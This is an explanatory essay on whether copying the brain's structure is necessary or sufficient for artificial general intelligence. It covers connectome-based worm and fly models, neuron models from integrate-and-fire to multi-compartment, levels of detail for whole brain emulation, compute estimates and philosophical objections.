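# Brain-inspired routes to artificial general intelligence, and whether copying the brain's structure is necessary or sufficient

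## The routes and the two claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people can do. The human brain already does that work, so some researchers hope to reach AGI by copying a brain in biological detail. Others want to borrow only the brain's principles, and some see no need to draw on the brain at all. The two common objections to copying are that a copy of the brain's structure would not be enough to reproduce intelligence and that an intelligent machine can be built without one.

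The usual test case is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long with about 300 nerve cells. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of the connections between these cells, the first complete one for any animal (Emmons, 2015, *The beginning of connectomics*). The map combined data from five worms and took 15 years to make. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at roughly 5,000 chemical and 600 electrical connections, not counting those to muscle. Groups in several countries have tried to turn the map into a working worm in a computer, but none has succeeded. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, covers 136 of the cells and can crawl forward in zigzags.

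People draw different lessons from this. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital models of small nervous systems, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. Michael Skuhersky, who also models the worm, argues in Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* that earlier teams could not watch a whole living worm's nervous system at work, and that today's microscopes make this possible. In *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, a neuroscientist who raised thousands of these worms notes that chatbots are already useful at work, yet nobody can write an algorithm that works like a worm. Chatbots were built without a finished copy of a nervous system.

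### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a nerve cell. It keeps a small voltage across its membrane, and signals from other neurons push that voltage up or down. In most animals, once the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike: a brief electrical pulse that runs down a fibre, the axon, towards other cells. (Most of the worm's neurons probably do not spike. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly instead.)

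The axon ends at synapses, junctions where the sending neuron releases a chemical that changes the voltage of the receiving neuron. An excitatory synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and an inhibitory synapse makes it less likely. Some pairs of neurons also share gap junctions, pores that let current pass directly between them.

Neuromodulators such as dopamine, serotonin and neuropeptides (short protein fragments) change how neurons and synapses respond, often at a distance from the cell that released them and for seconds to hours. The same circuit can therefore behave differently in a hungry animal and a fed one.

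A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system, or in a stated part of it, and the synapses between them. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes it as a large table of numbers. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, sometimes with a minus sign for inhibition. The table does not record how much current a synapse passes, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how readily the receiving cell fires. Researchers make the map by slicing preserved tissue and imaging the slices with an electron microscope, so the animal is dead before the mapping begins.

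The term AGI is less settled than any of these. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* reports no consensus among experts and lists several kinds of definition, taken from a 2023 Google DeepMind survey. Some are based on performance on cognitive tasks or economically valuable work, others on consciousness or analogy to the human brain. A definition that requires a machine to resemble a brain settles part of the dispute in advance, because it excludes any machine unlike a brain, whereas a definition based on performance leaves the question open.

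### Four routes, from nearest the brain to furthest

Whole brain emulation stays closest to the brain's structure. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) describes a version in which engineers scan a particular person's brain, translate the scan into a model and run the model on a computer. Nobody has done this for any animal. OpenWorm, an open-source project that began around 2011, is working on this at the smallest scale available by trying to model the worm *C. elegans* from its ion channels up to its behaviour.

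A second group would run the brain's own learning algorithms without copying anyone's brain. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in the Foresight Institute's *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI* that about 96 percent of the human brain runs scaled-up learning algorithms, and that engineers could plausibly build AGI on the same algorithms within decades, long before whole brain emulation. He says the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, learns nearly everything from scratch, while older structures beneath it supply the rewards that steer the learning. If so, engineers need only the learning rule, a rough architecture and a reward signal, and the system would learn the rest from experience. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides think instead that evolution built specialised content into the cortex. If they are right, this route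 would involve much more copying. One working example of the route is the Thousand Brains Project, in which Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) derive an AI system from what they take to be the operating principles of the neocortex. The system learns through sensing and movement.

Other systems borrow more loosely from neuroscience. Convolutional neural networks, long the standard tool for recognising images, are the textbook example. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) traces their design to recordings from the visual cortex of mammals, where some cells respond to a feature at one spot in the visual field and others pool such responses over a wider area. The network's layers similarly alternate between filtering and pooling, but the rest of the network need not resemble a cortex. Much of NeuroAI, a field that uses ideas or data from neuroscience to improve AI and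 uses AI to model brains, borrows from the brain this loosely.

The route furthest from copying the brain is what Eth calls de novo AGI, in which people design a system without using the brain as a model. A pure example is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment, favours the simpler ones and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly. Large language models are the practical example, but they fall somewhere between this route and the looser kind of brain inspiration, because their artificial neurons are distantly based on biological ones.

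The four routes lie on a scale, and some projects fall between them. Eth notes that a model of a generic human brain, as opposed to a particular person's, would fall between emulation and brain-inspired design. Deca, Barry and Chakrabarty (2024), in *Can we accurately bridge neurobiology to brain-inspired AGI*, mention replicating only selected features, such as spiking or the branching shape of neurons. Eth also points out that emulation can get by with little theory of how intelligence works but needs an enormous amount of detail about the brain, whereas borrowing the brain's principles requires a lot of theory and little detail.

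### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches its target's outputs when given the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever its internal processes. An emulation also matches the outputs, but does so by reproducing the processes in the target that cause them, down to a stated level of detail. The level has to be stated because a model can reproduce the causes at the level of whole neurons and ignore the molecules inside them.

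Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the writer's brain state. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

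In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) deliberately connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The hybrid walked very much like a fly, but the researchers call the result biologically meaningless. Lifelike behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model has the biology right, at least where a trained component connects the wiring to the body.

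The meaning of "whole brain" also varies. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, follow a convention in which it normally means the cortex, with each region reduced to a few equations. Zanichelli and colleagues require at least 90 percent of the neurons in the target brain, a threshold BAAIWorm misses because its 136 cells are fewer than half of the worm's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues also assess faithfulness separately from classification, so a model might qualify as an emulation and still reproduce the brain poorly.

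AGI does not require simulating or emulating a person, because a machine could do everything people can do without matching the outputs of any particular person. Emulation also does not guarantee AGI, since a perfect emulation of a worm would be a major scientific achievement but far from AGI.

### What "not sufficient" can mean

The claim is often only that a wiring diagram does not specify a working model. For example, a neuron might have ten excitatory inputs that arrive together, each raising its voltage by one millivolt. The neuron fires if its threshold is eight millivolts above rest but not if it is twelve, even though the connectome is the same in both cases.

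Hardly anyone disputes this. Even models that add very little to a connectome contain something besides wiring. The best-known fly model gives every neuron the same textbook properties and, as Mineault explains, multiplies every connection by one constant that its builders found by trial and error. Researchers disagree more seriously about how much the missing information matters, and results from the fly have complicated the lesson of the worm. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) kept those published settings and ran 172,433 fly neurons inside a simulated body without training. The fly reached 95 percent of the odour sources in its arenas. When they shuffled which neurons connect to which, keeping each cell's number of connections, it reached 18 percent. Even with the original wiring, some pathways failed,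 including an escape circuit that worked only after the team added an electrical connection by hand.

The record of the worm counts against structural copies, meaning models built from anatomy alone. None of this bears directly on whole brain emulation, which by definition includes the dynamics that a connectome lacks. The worm's record would count against emulation only if it showed that nobody can obtain the measurements beyond anatomy, which is Skuhersky's question about instruments.

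A bolder claim is that a model with the right structure, and even the right dynamics, would still not be intelligent. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) offer one version in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, hypothesising that embodiment, a continuous exchange with an environment through senses and actions, is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for general intelligence. They observe that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. But every agreed example is also alive, so the same inference would rule out machines altogether. Byrnes argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that if a body turns out to matter, developers can give the system a virtual one or a robot, and if hormones matter, they can write code for hormones. Byrnes adds that the Irish author Christopher Nolan had lifelong quadriplegia and wrote acclaimed books.

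The reply is a good one as far as it goes, though it passes over the cost of building a rich enough virtual world.

Another version concerns consciousness. Alan Jasanoff, a neuroscientist at MIT, doubts in the McGovern Institute's piece that a full map of the brain's neurons and their interactions would explain why experience feels like anything. Philosophers seriously debate this, along with functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. But someone could share Jasanoff's doubt and still expect an emulation to pass every test the original could.

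Finally, whether an emulation would count as AGI, or only as a copied human, is mostly a question of definition. Eth lists emulation as one of three types of AGI, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as a pathway to AGI that does not depend on advances in machine learning. One substantive complication is that no single person can do all the cognitive work that people can do, so an emulation of one person would start with that person's gaps. It would have to fill them by learning, or work alongside emulations of other people.

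### What "not necessary" can mean

The least contested of these claims is that AGI is possible without copying a brain's structure. Eth would prefer emulation to come first for safety reasons, but still treats de novo AGI as a real path. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to arrive well before anyone emulates a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues list the usual motives for emulation as basic insight, a test bed for medical treatments, and AI whose architecture mirrors ours. None of these motives depends on emulation being the only route to AGI.

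Researchers dispute whether AGI is possible without the brain's *algorithms*. Byrnes argues that algorithms like the brain's can certainly reach AGI, since humans and their societies are proof, and that today's language models are not AGI. People can write a business plan, found a company and grow it over years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, and Byrnes says language models fall far short of doing this without human help. Fellous and colleagues point out that animals learn on every time scale from seconds to a lifetime, whereas a language model goes through one long training run and then answers questions without updating its weights. But they allow that such models may already show a "simulated" general intelligence.

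These arguments show that brain-like algorithms would be enough, but not that other algorithms would fail. A list of what current models cannot do needs checking against each new model.

The most sweeping claim is that AGI needs no input from neuroscience. This is hard to test against the history of AI, because the artificial neuron and the convolutional network had already brought some neuroscience into the field, but some people defend it as a claim about the future. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) reports the argument that the brain is needlessly complex, and that engineers should take inspiration only from its high-level functions, such as reasoning. It also cites a counterargument from Randal Koene, an advocate of brain emulation, who likened this approach to reverse engineering a computer chip after watching five hand-picked programs run on it. The review's own view is that neuroscience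 will continue to help. Fellous and colleagues agree, and think it could widen the scope of AI and cut its energy use. Neuroscience could be useful in these ways even if AGI is possible without it.

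## How much biological detail a brain model can contain

Anyone planning a brain emulation has to decide how much detail to include. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe the options on a scale of eleven levels, adapted from one John Fiala presented at an Oxford workshop in 2007.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
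| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and changing synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in parts of each neuron |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
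| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those proteins sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

A more detailed brain model requires less understanding of what the brain's parts compute, but more computing power. A model of brain regions takes little computing power to run, but its builders must know what each region computes, which may be extremely complicated. A model of molecules would rest on fairly well-understood mechanics, but it would need enormous amounts of data and computer time.

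In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants guessed that emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need level 8 or 9. These guesses should not carry much weight.

### Scale separation

Any brain model that leaves out individual atoms relies on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. In some systems, the large, slow processes do not depend on the details of the small, fast ones, so a modeller can replace those details with a summary. Software that imitates an old computer can run its programs by tracking the bits in memory, without modelling the currents in the wires. Physicists can likewise predict how the light in a laser grows and fades without following every atom. Turbulence is their counterexample, because predicting the large-scale flow of a turbulent fluid requires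 simulating the small-scale flow too.

Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains have no cut-off below which finer detail can be ignored. They suggest that the cut-off might lie at the synapse, where a handful of variables might stand in for the roughly 200 chemicals involved in changing its strength, or at the point where concentrations can replace individual molecules. They think it less likely that a model could ignore single neurons and track only minicolumns, which are small vertical groups of cortical cells. Experiments give some support for keeping individual neurons in the model, since stimulating one can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, but this does not show that a model needs finer detail.

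Even at the right level of detail, no model would match a brain spike for spike indefinitely. Networks of only three neurons can be chaotic, which means that tiny differences in the starting state grow until the resulting patterns of activity have nothing in common. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the original brain could plausibly have produced the same activity.

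Randal Koene, who attended the workshop, argues in MIRI's *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014) that its white paper was not a roadmap. He says it dealt almost entirely with scanning structure and skipped system identification, which means using a system's inputs and outputs to work out the rules it follows. The objection is serious because a modeller cannot tell which details are safe to summarise without knowing how the cells respond.

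### Three models of a neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron belongs at level 4. It treats the whole cell as a single point with one voltage. If V is the voltage above its resting value, then

τ · dV/dt = −V + R · I

Here, I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, and the time constant τ sets how fast the voltage V leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets V.

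Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest, and an excitatory input arrives every 5 milliseconds, instantly adding 5 millivolts. Between inputs, the voltage above rest falls to e^(−5/20), or about 0.78, of its value.

| Time (ms) | Voltage left over (mV) | After the new input (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 11.9 |
| 15 | 9.3 | 14.3 |
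| 20 | 11.1 | 16.1, so the cell fires |

If the inputs come every 10 milliseconds instead, the voltage never passes 12.7 millivolts and the cell never fires. The cell also doesn't fire if the inputs arrive at the original interval but τ is 10 milliseconds. A connectome includes neither the time constant nor the threshold.

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a more detailed model in 1952, based on experiments on the giant axon of the squid. It replaces the fixed threshold with the ion channels that produce a spike:

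C · dV/dt = I − gNa·m³·h·(V − ENa) − gK·n⁴·(V − EK) − gL·(V − EL)

V is now the actual membrane voltage and C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge. The three subtracted terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a general leak current. Each g is the maximum conductance of one type of channel, and each E is the voltage at which the current through that channel type stops. m, h and n range from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each changes according to its own equation, at a rate that depends on the voltage.

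A spike begins when input current raises the voltage, which quickly increases m and opens the sodium channels. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage further, which opens more channels. About a millisecond later, h has fallen, which shuts the sodium channels, and n has risen, which lets potassium out, so the voltage drops. The low h and high n briefly make another spike difficult. The equations produce both the threshold and the recovery period, so researchers don't have to add them separately. Researchers can also simulate a drug that blocks half the potassium channels, which they can't do with the integrate-and-fire equation because it has no term for those channels.

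This detail takes a lot of computation. Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce a comparison by Eugene Izhikevich in which an integrate-and-fire neuron takes 5 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond and a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes 1,200. Izhikevich's own model takes 13, yet it reproduces 21 of the firing behaviours on his list, while Hodgkin-Huxley reproduces 19. This is decent evidence that a modeller who cares only about when a cell fires can summarise its channels. But the comparison covers only current arriving at the cell body and leaves out dendrites, the branches where most inputs land.

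A multi-compartment model represents a neuron's branches by dividing the cell into short segments, each with its own voltage and its own equation, often of the Hodgkin-Huxley kind. An extra term in each equation represents the current between neighbouring segments, which is proportional to the difference in their voltages. The usual guideline is to keep segments short enough that neighbouring voltages differ by only about 5 percent, which in heavily branched cells means segments of 10 micrometres or less.

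When a model divides a neuron into segments, the position and order of its inputs matter. In a simulated branch with nine synapses, the voltage at the cell body depends on whether the synapses fire from the tip inwards or from the base outwards. An integrate-and-fire neuron with nine equal synapses gives the same response either way. It is unsettled how many segments a model needs. Sandberg and Bostrom allow for about 10,000 per neuron, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues report a view that two to five are enough in many situations.

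### How complex one neuron is

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured a neuron's complexity by how large an artificial network must be to copy its behavior. They simulated a neuron, fed it random input spikes, and trained a network to predict from those inputs, for each millisecond, the neuron's voltage and whether it would fire.

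A network with one hidden unit was enough to fit an integrate-and-fire cell with 100 synapses and the same time constant and input size as the worked example above. Ordinary fully connected networks failed to fit a detailed multi-compartment model of a pyramidal cell, a large excitatory neuron, from layer 5 of the rat's cortex. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every moment in time, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels and accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in the cell's voltage. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers.

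Most of that depth came from NMDA receptors, which pass current only when the transmitter is present and the voltage of the surrounding membrane is already raised. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on whether its neighbours are active. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units fitted it equally well.

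*In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, Beniaguev and colleagues' research centre at the Hebrew University, puts one cortical neuron at roughly 600 to 900 artificial units. The experiment trained a network to imitate a simulated neuron that received random inputs, so it measured what the cell could do, not what a brain uses it for. It therefore does not show that a brain is hundreds of times more powerful than its neuron count suggests, as people sometimes infer. Beniaguev and colleagues also stress that their network size is an upper bound, since a smaller network that their training did not find might work. They add that only the network's input layer would correspond to synapses that learn, while the weights in the deeper layers stay fixed because they describe the cell.

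The caution about the upper bound proved justified. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), a purpose-built model matched the spikes of the same kind of detailed layer 5 cell with a few thousand parameters, where the convolutional network had needed millions. It keeps several memory values, each of which fades at its own rate:

m(t) = λ · m(t−1) + (1 − λ) · f(inputs, m(t−1)), with λ = e^(−Δt/τ)

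The factor λ is the same leak as in the integrate-and-fire neuron, but this model has many time constants instead of one, and a small neural network, f, combines the inputs with the cell's current state. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) builds whole networks from these neurons, so that the complexity of each cell can vary while the wiring stays the same. In these networks, the benefit of matching the wiring to the layout of the senses depends on how much each cell can compute.

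Most researchers now accept that a cortical neuron does more than add up its inputs. In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel argued that predicting a pyramidal cell's output takes a network of at least two layers, as *Dendrites and Efficiency* recounts. The review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that some human dendrites respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together, which a unit that adds its inputs and applies a threshold cannot do.

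For emulation, this result counts against stopping at simple point neurons, but it also shows that a compact formula can replace thousands of equations for channels and branches. Davison and Appukuttan (2022), in *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry*, see such formulas as a way to simulate large circuits efficiently. Each formula matches only the cell's inputs and outputs, so it simulates the neuron rather than emulating it. A brain model built from accurate formulas could still emulate the brain at the level of whole cells.

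### The minimal brain emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder treats detail as a single scale. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) split it into seven dimensions, because a model may have excellent wiring and very crude neurons. The last column below lists their conditions for a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model needs to count as an emulation. These conditions come from the website that accompanies their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

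| Dimension | Least detail | In between | Most detail | Minimal emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial | Statistical rules | Complete, verified connectome | Accurate connectome |
| Neurons covered | Small circuit | Brain areas, then about the whole brain | About the whole body | Approximately all |
| Cell types | One | Excitatory and inhibitory, then subclasses | Diverse, perhaps with non-neuronal cells | Diverse |
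| Plasticity | None | Short-term change, then rules based on spike timing | Growth and pruning of connections | Not listed |
| Neuron model | None | Non-spiking units, then point neurons | Compartments | Point neurons or better |
| Neuromodulation | None | One chemical, then several | Interacting systems with feedback | Not listed |
| Time resolution | None | Slower than spikes, then matching them | Microseconds or faster | Matching spikes |

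(The website also raises the threshold for a "whole brain" from 90 to 95 percent of neurons.)

The absence of plasticity matters most for AGI. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation whose synapses never changed would resemble a "severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia", unable to form lasting new memories. A human emulation could therefore meet the minimal standard and still be unable to learn a new job. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), a report led by Schons, uses a stricter standard for a "biologically faithful" emulation. This standard adds full plasticity, multi-compartment neurons, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body, and no existing model comes close to meeting it.

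### What it costs to run

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron with its synapses takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. Most of that goes on the synapses, because an integrate-and-fire cell body needs only a few thousand operations per second. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and multiplying gives:

- **Computing:** 21 to 280 trillion operations per second.
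- **Memory:** 1.05 to 2.1 terabytes.

A single modern AI chip can do the arithmetic, but the model's memory alone would fill four to eight of the largest chips the report considers, which hold 288 gigabytes each. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that about 20 chips would be needed in practice.

The same multiplication for 86 billion human neurons gives 26 to 344 quadrillion operations per second and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. The memory figure agrees with the report's website, but the website's computing figure, about 10 quintillion operations per second, is 29 to 390 times higher. Its figure for the mouse is similarly inflated. The difference probably comes from how the program updates synapses. A program that updates 10,000 synapses per neuron every tenth of a millisecond makes 100 million updates per neuron per second. At one operation per update, simulating a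 human brain would take 8.6 quintillion operations per second. A program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives needs far fewer operations.

The human total is only illustrative for other reasons too. It assumes that a human neuron takes as much computation to simulate as a mouse neuron, yet modelled human pyramidal cells can support about 25 independent NMDA spikes, local surges in the dendrites, against 14 in the rat. The estimate also leaves out long-term learning, neuromodulators and glia, the non-neuronal cells of the brain. It assumes one level of detail, and other levels give very different totals. With 10,000 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments, a single neuron would take 12 billion operations per second, and a human brain about 10²¹. That is 3,000 times the upper figure above, and about ten times the theoretical peak of the 100,000-chip Colossus cluster that xAI had assembled by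 2024. Replacing each detailed neuron with a simpler model that has a few thousand parameters, each used about once a millisecond, would bring this back down to a few million operations per second per neuron. Near the finest level of detail, simulating individual atoms is impractical because such simulations usually cover nanoseconds and at best a few microseconds, whereas an ion channel can take milliseconds to open.

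Researchers at Fudan University in China have run a model with 86 billion neurons. Schons reports that it used 14,000 chips, ran at 1/120th of real speed and simulated about five minutes of brain activity. The researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan a million times coarser than a cell, and gave each neuron 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real one has. The run shows that hardware is not the main obstacle, which *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies as a shortage of good experimental data.

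### Finding out which details matter

Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows which details a faithful emulation needs. Estimates from 2008 for a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on the level of detail simulated. Gap junctions, particular proteins, glia and neuromodulators might each be essential or safe to summarise.

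They propose settling the question by experiment, with a "detail-first" strategy in the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly. Researchers would record an animal's neural activity, map the wiring and molecules of that same individual, and build a model with as much of this detail as possible. They could then remove one feature at a time and check whether the model still predicts recordings not used to fit it. Beniaguev and colleagues did much the same when they removed the NMDA receptors from one simulated cell. For the zebrafish, success can be measured with ZAPBench, which tests how well a model predicts 30 seconds of activity in more than 70,000 neurons from the previous 10 seconds. Passive recordings will probably not be enough, because different settings of a model can fit them equally well, so researchers would also switch chosen neurons on and off and measure the effects.

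The data needed for a complete brain model do not exist yet. Schons says that the best recordings cover about half of the neurons in an immobilised worm and less than a third in a crawling one. One researcher quoted in the McGovern Institute's piece wants to add the chemical signature of each connection to the wiring diagram, along with imaging of the whole animal as it behaves. Progress may still be quick. Muir (2026) writes in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years.

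An answer from a small animal would not necessarily apply to humans. Most of the worm's neurons do not spike, and a fly's neurons differ from a person's, so a detail that proves unnecessary in either might matter in a human cortex. No one can repeat the full experiment in a mammal either, because recording every neuron in so large a brain is out of reach for the foreseeable future. Zanichelli and colleagues would instead use small animals to learn how to predict function from structure and molecules, then apply that rule to preserved mammalian brains. This would work only if the details that matter can be detected in preserved tissue.

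## The case for emulating a brain, and the large projects that tried

Supporters of whole brain emulation think it could produce AGI even if nobody ever works out what intelligence is. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A human brain produces general intelligence.
2. A computer could compute whatever the brain does to produce it.
3. At some level of detail, a copy of the brain would do what the original does.
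4. People can scan a brain, translate the scan into a model at that level, and run the model.

If all of this is true, engineers can build AGI without a theory of intelligence. This relies on an assumption Sandberg calls "nonorganicism", that engineers have to understand the brain's parts and how they interact, but not the brain as a whole. In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) argues that this shortcut is both the main attraction of emulation and where it fails.

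### The premises and their critics

Some philosophers doubt that the brain alone makes people generally intelligent. On the embodied view of the mind, moving around is part of thinking, and on the extended view, even a phone can be part of someone's mind. Mandelbaum, much like Byrnes, replies that anyone who could copy a brain could also give the copy senses, a way to act and a few objects to act on.

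It is harder to say which brain to copy. An adult's intelligence depends a lot on twenty years of experience, and Schons expects the first emulations to be generic models that combine data from many individuals, without any one person's memories. A generic human brain might have to go through childhood before it could do a job, which would require synapses that change and a computer fast enough to simulate those years in a reasonable time.

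Mandelbaum grants, for the sake of argument, that a computer could do the brain's work, assuming that every mental event is a physical event and that the Church-Turing thesis covers neural events. The thesis holds that a Turing machine, a very simple idealised computer, can compute anything that a step-by-step procedure can. A sceptic can fairly object that the thesis is about procedures, and that somebody still has to show that neurons follow one. The usual reply is that a computer can solve equations like Hodgkin and Huxley's precisely enough that the error is smaller than the brain's own noise. The sceptic would then need to find something in neurons that affects what people do and that no such equation can approximate, which is possible but would be a big surprise.

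Most of Mandelbaum's paper is about whether a copy at a workable level of detail would preserve the mind. He thinks most theorists have the connectome in mind, and that it is too coarse. Drugs can quickly make someone sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing any connections, so the same connectome can go with very different psychological states. He thinks this leaves supporters of emulation with two bad options. Consciousness may depend on the particular biology of neurons, in which case a computer model wouldn't be conscious. Or the functions that make up a mind may lie below the level of the neuron, possibly far below it, in which case the builders would need much more data and understanding, and emulation would no longer be a shortcut.

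The biological theory of consciousness comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who supports it with an experiment on memory. People briefly see three rows of four letters. If the experimenter then points to a row, they can name three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Otherwise, they can name only three or four of the twelve. Block concludes that people consciously see all the letters but can report only a few. If so, a rival account, global workspace theory, is wrong to treat consciousness as just information that is available for speech and reasoning. Mandelbaum claims only that Block's theory is still a live option.

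There are more options than he suggests between a bare connectome and a molecule-by-molecule copy, and the participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop mostly expected to need one of these. A model can include the concentration of serotonin without including every serotonin molecule. The drug example shows that a brain model needs some variables like this, but nobody knows yet how many.

Mandelbaum also argues that a copy without feelings might have no desires, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. Without desires it might not have beliefs either, and it would be a giant calculator that nobody knew how to motivate. But an accurate emulation sends the same signals to its muscles, real or virtual, as the original brain would have sent. If the original would have sat down and worked on a problem, so would the copy. A missing feeling could stop the copy from working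 only by changing which neurons fire, and in that case the copy would not be an accurate emulation. The copy could therefore do the work even if philosophers still disagreed about whether it really wanted anything.

Whether anyone can scan a brain and run it is mostly an engineering question. Emulation might not require a theory of intelligence, but it would require a very good theory of neurons. Researchers can't record a whole human brain, so they would need a rule for predicting function from structure and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues hope to learn that rule from small animals, but nobody has it yet.

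### Emulation as a hedge

Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, makes a more modest case. He starts from a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects the effective computing power behind AI to grow by about ten orders of magnitude this decade. Growth would then slow sharply, because hardly anyone could afford a cluster that costs much more than $100 billion to $1 trillion. Aschenbrenner concludes that if AGI arrives soon at all, it will probably arrive during the period of fast growth.

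Koene considers a case in which further scaling costs too much and progress depends on new ideas, which might have to come from the human brain. He prefers emulation to neuroscience in general because he thinks the brain gets its abilities from several algorithms working together. With a model built from the scanned circuits of one individual, researchers could follow a single thought from beginning to end.

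Emulation is fairly cheap insurance. Schons thinks a good emulation of an animal with under a million neurons would cost about $100 million, a thousandth of the price of the cheapest cluster in Aschenbrenner's range. But it may not help in time, since emulating a fly is a long way from emulating a person, and new ideas could also come from ordinary AI research. Koene also wants emulation for the insights it would give, whereas the original argument was that it would let engineers do without them.

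### Recording, mapping and modelling

Zanichelli and colleagues divide brain emulation into three capabilities: recording activity in a living brain, mapping its structure after death, and building a model from both. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it. The table shows how far recording and mapping had progressed when they published in 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Most neurons recorded at once | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses |
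|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | About 50% | About ten complete nervous systems |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | About 80% | Whole brain imaged, corrections still under way |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Tens of thousands | A complete female brain, and a complete male brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 million, or 1% | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain |
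| Human | About 86 billion | About 100 with one probe | One cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain |

The zebrafish figure makes brain recording seem more advanced than it is. To see that many cells, researchers use proteins that glow when calcium enters an active neuron. Calcium changes slowly, and the microscopes that cover nearly the whole zebrafish brain take only one to four pictures a second, so these recordings miss individual spikes. Newer proteins that respond to voltage can show spikes, but researchers can record fewer cells with them, and for shorter periods.

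In a mouse, the main obstacle is that brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The record, about a million neurons, came from imaging the upper surface of the cortex twice a second, which gives two million measurements a second. Schons calculates that sampling every neuron 200 times a second would give 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse, or 7,000 times as many, and 17 trillion for a human.

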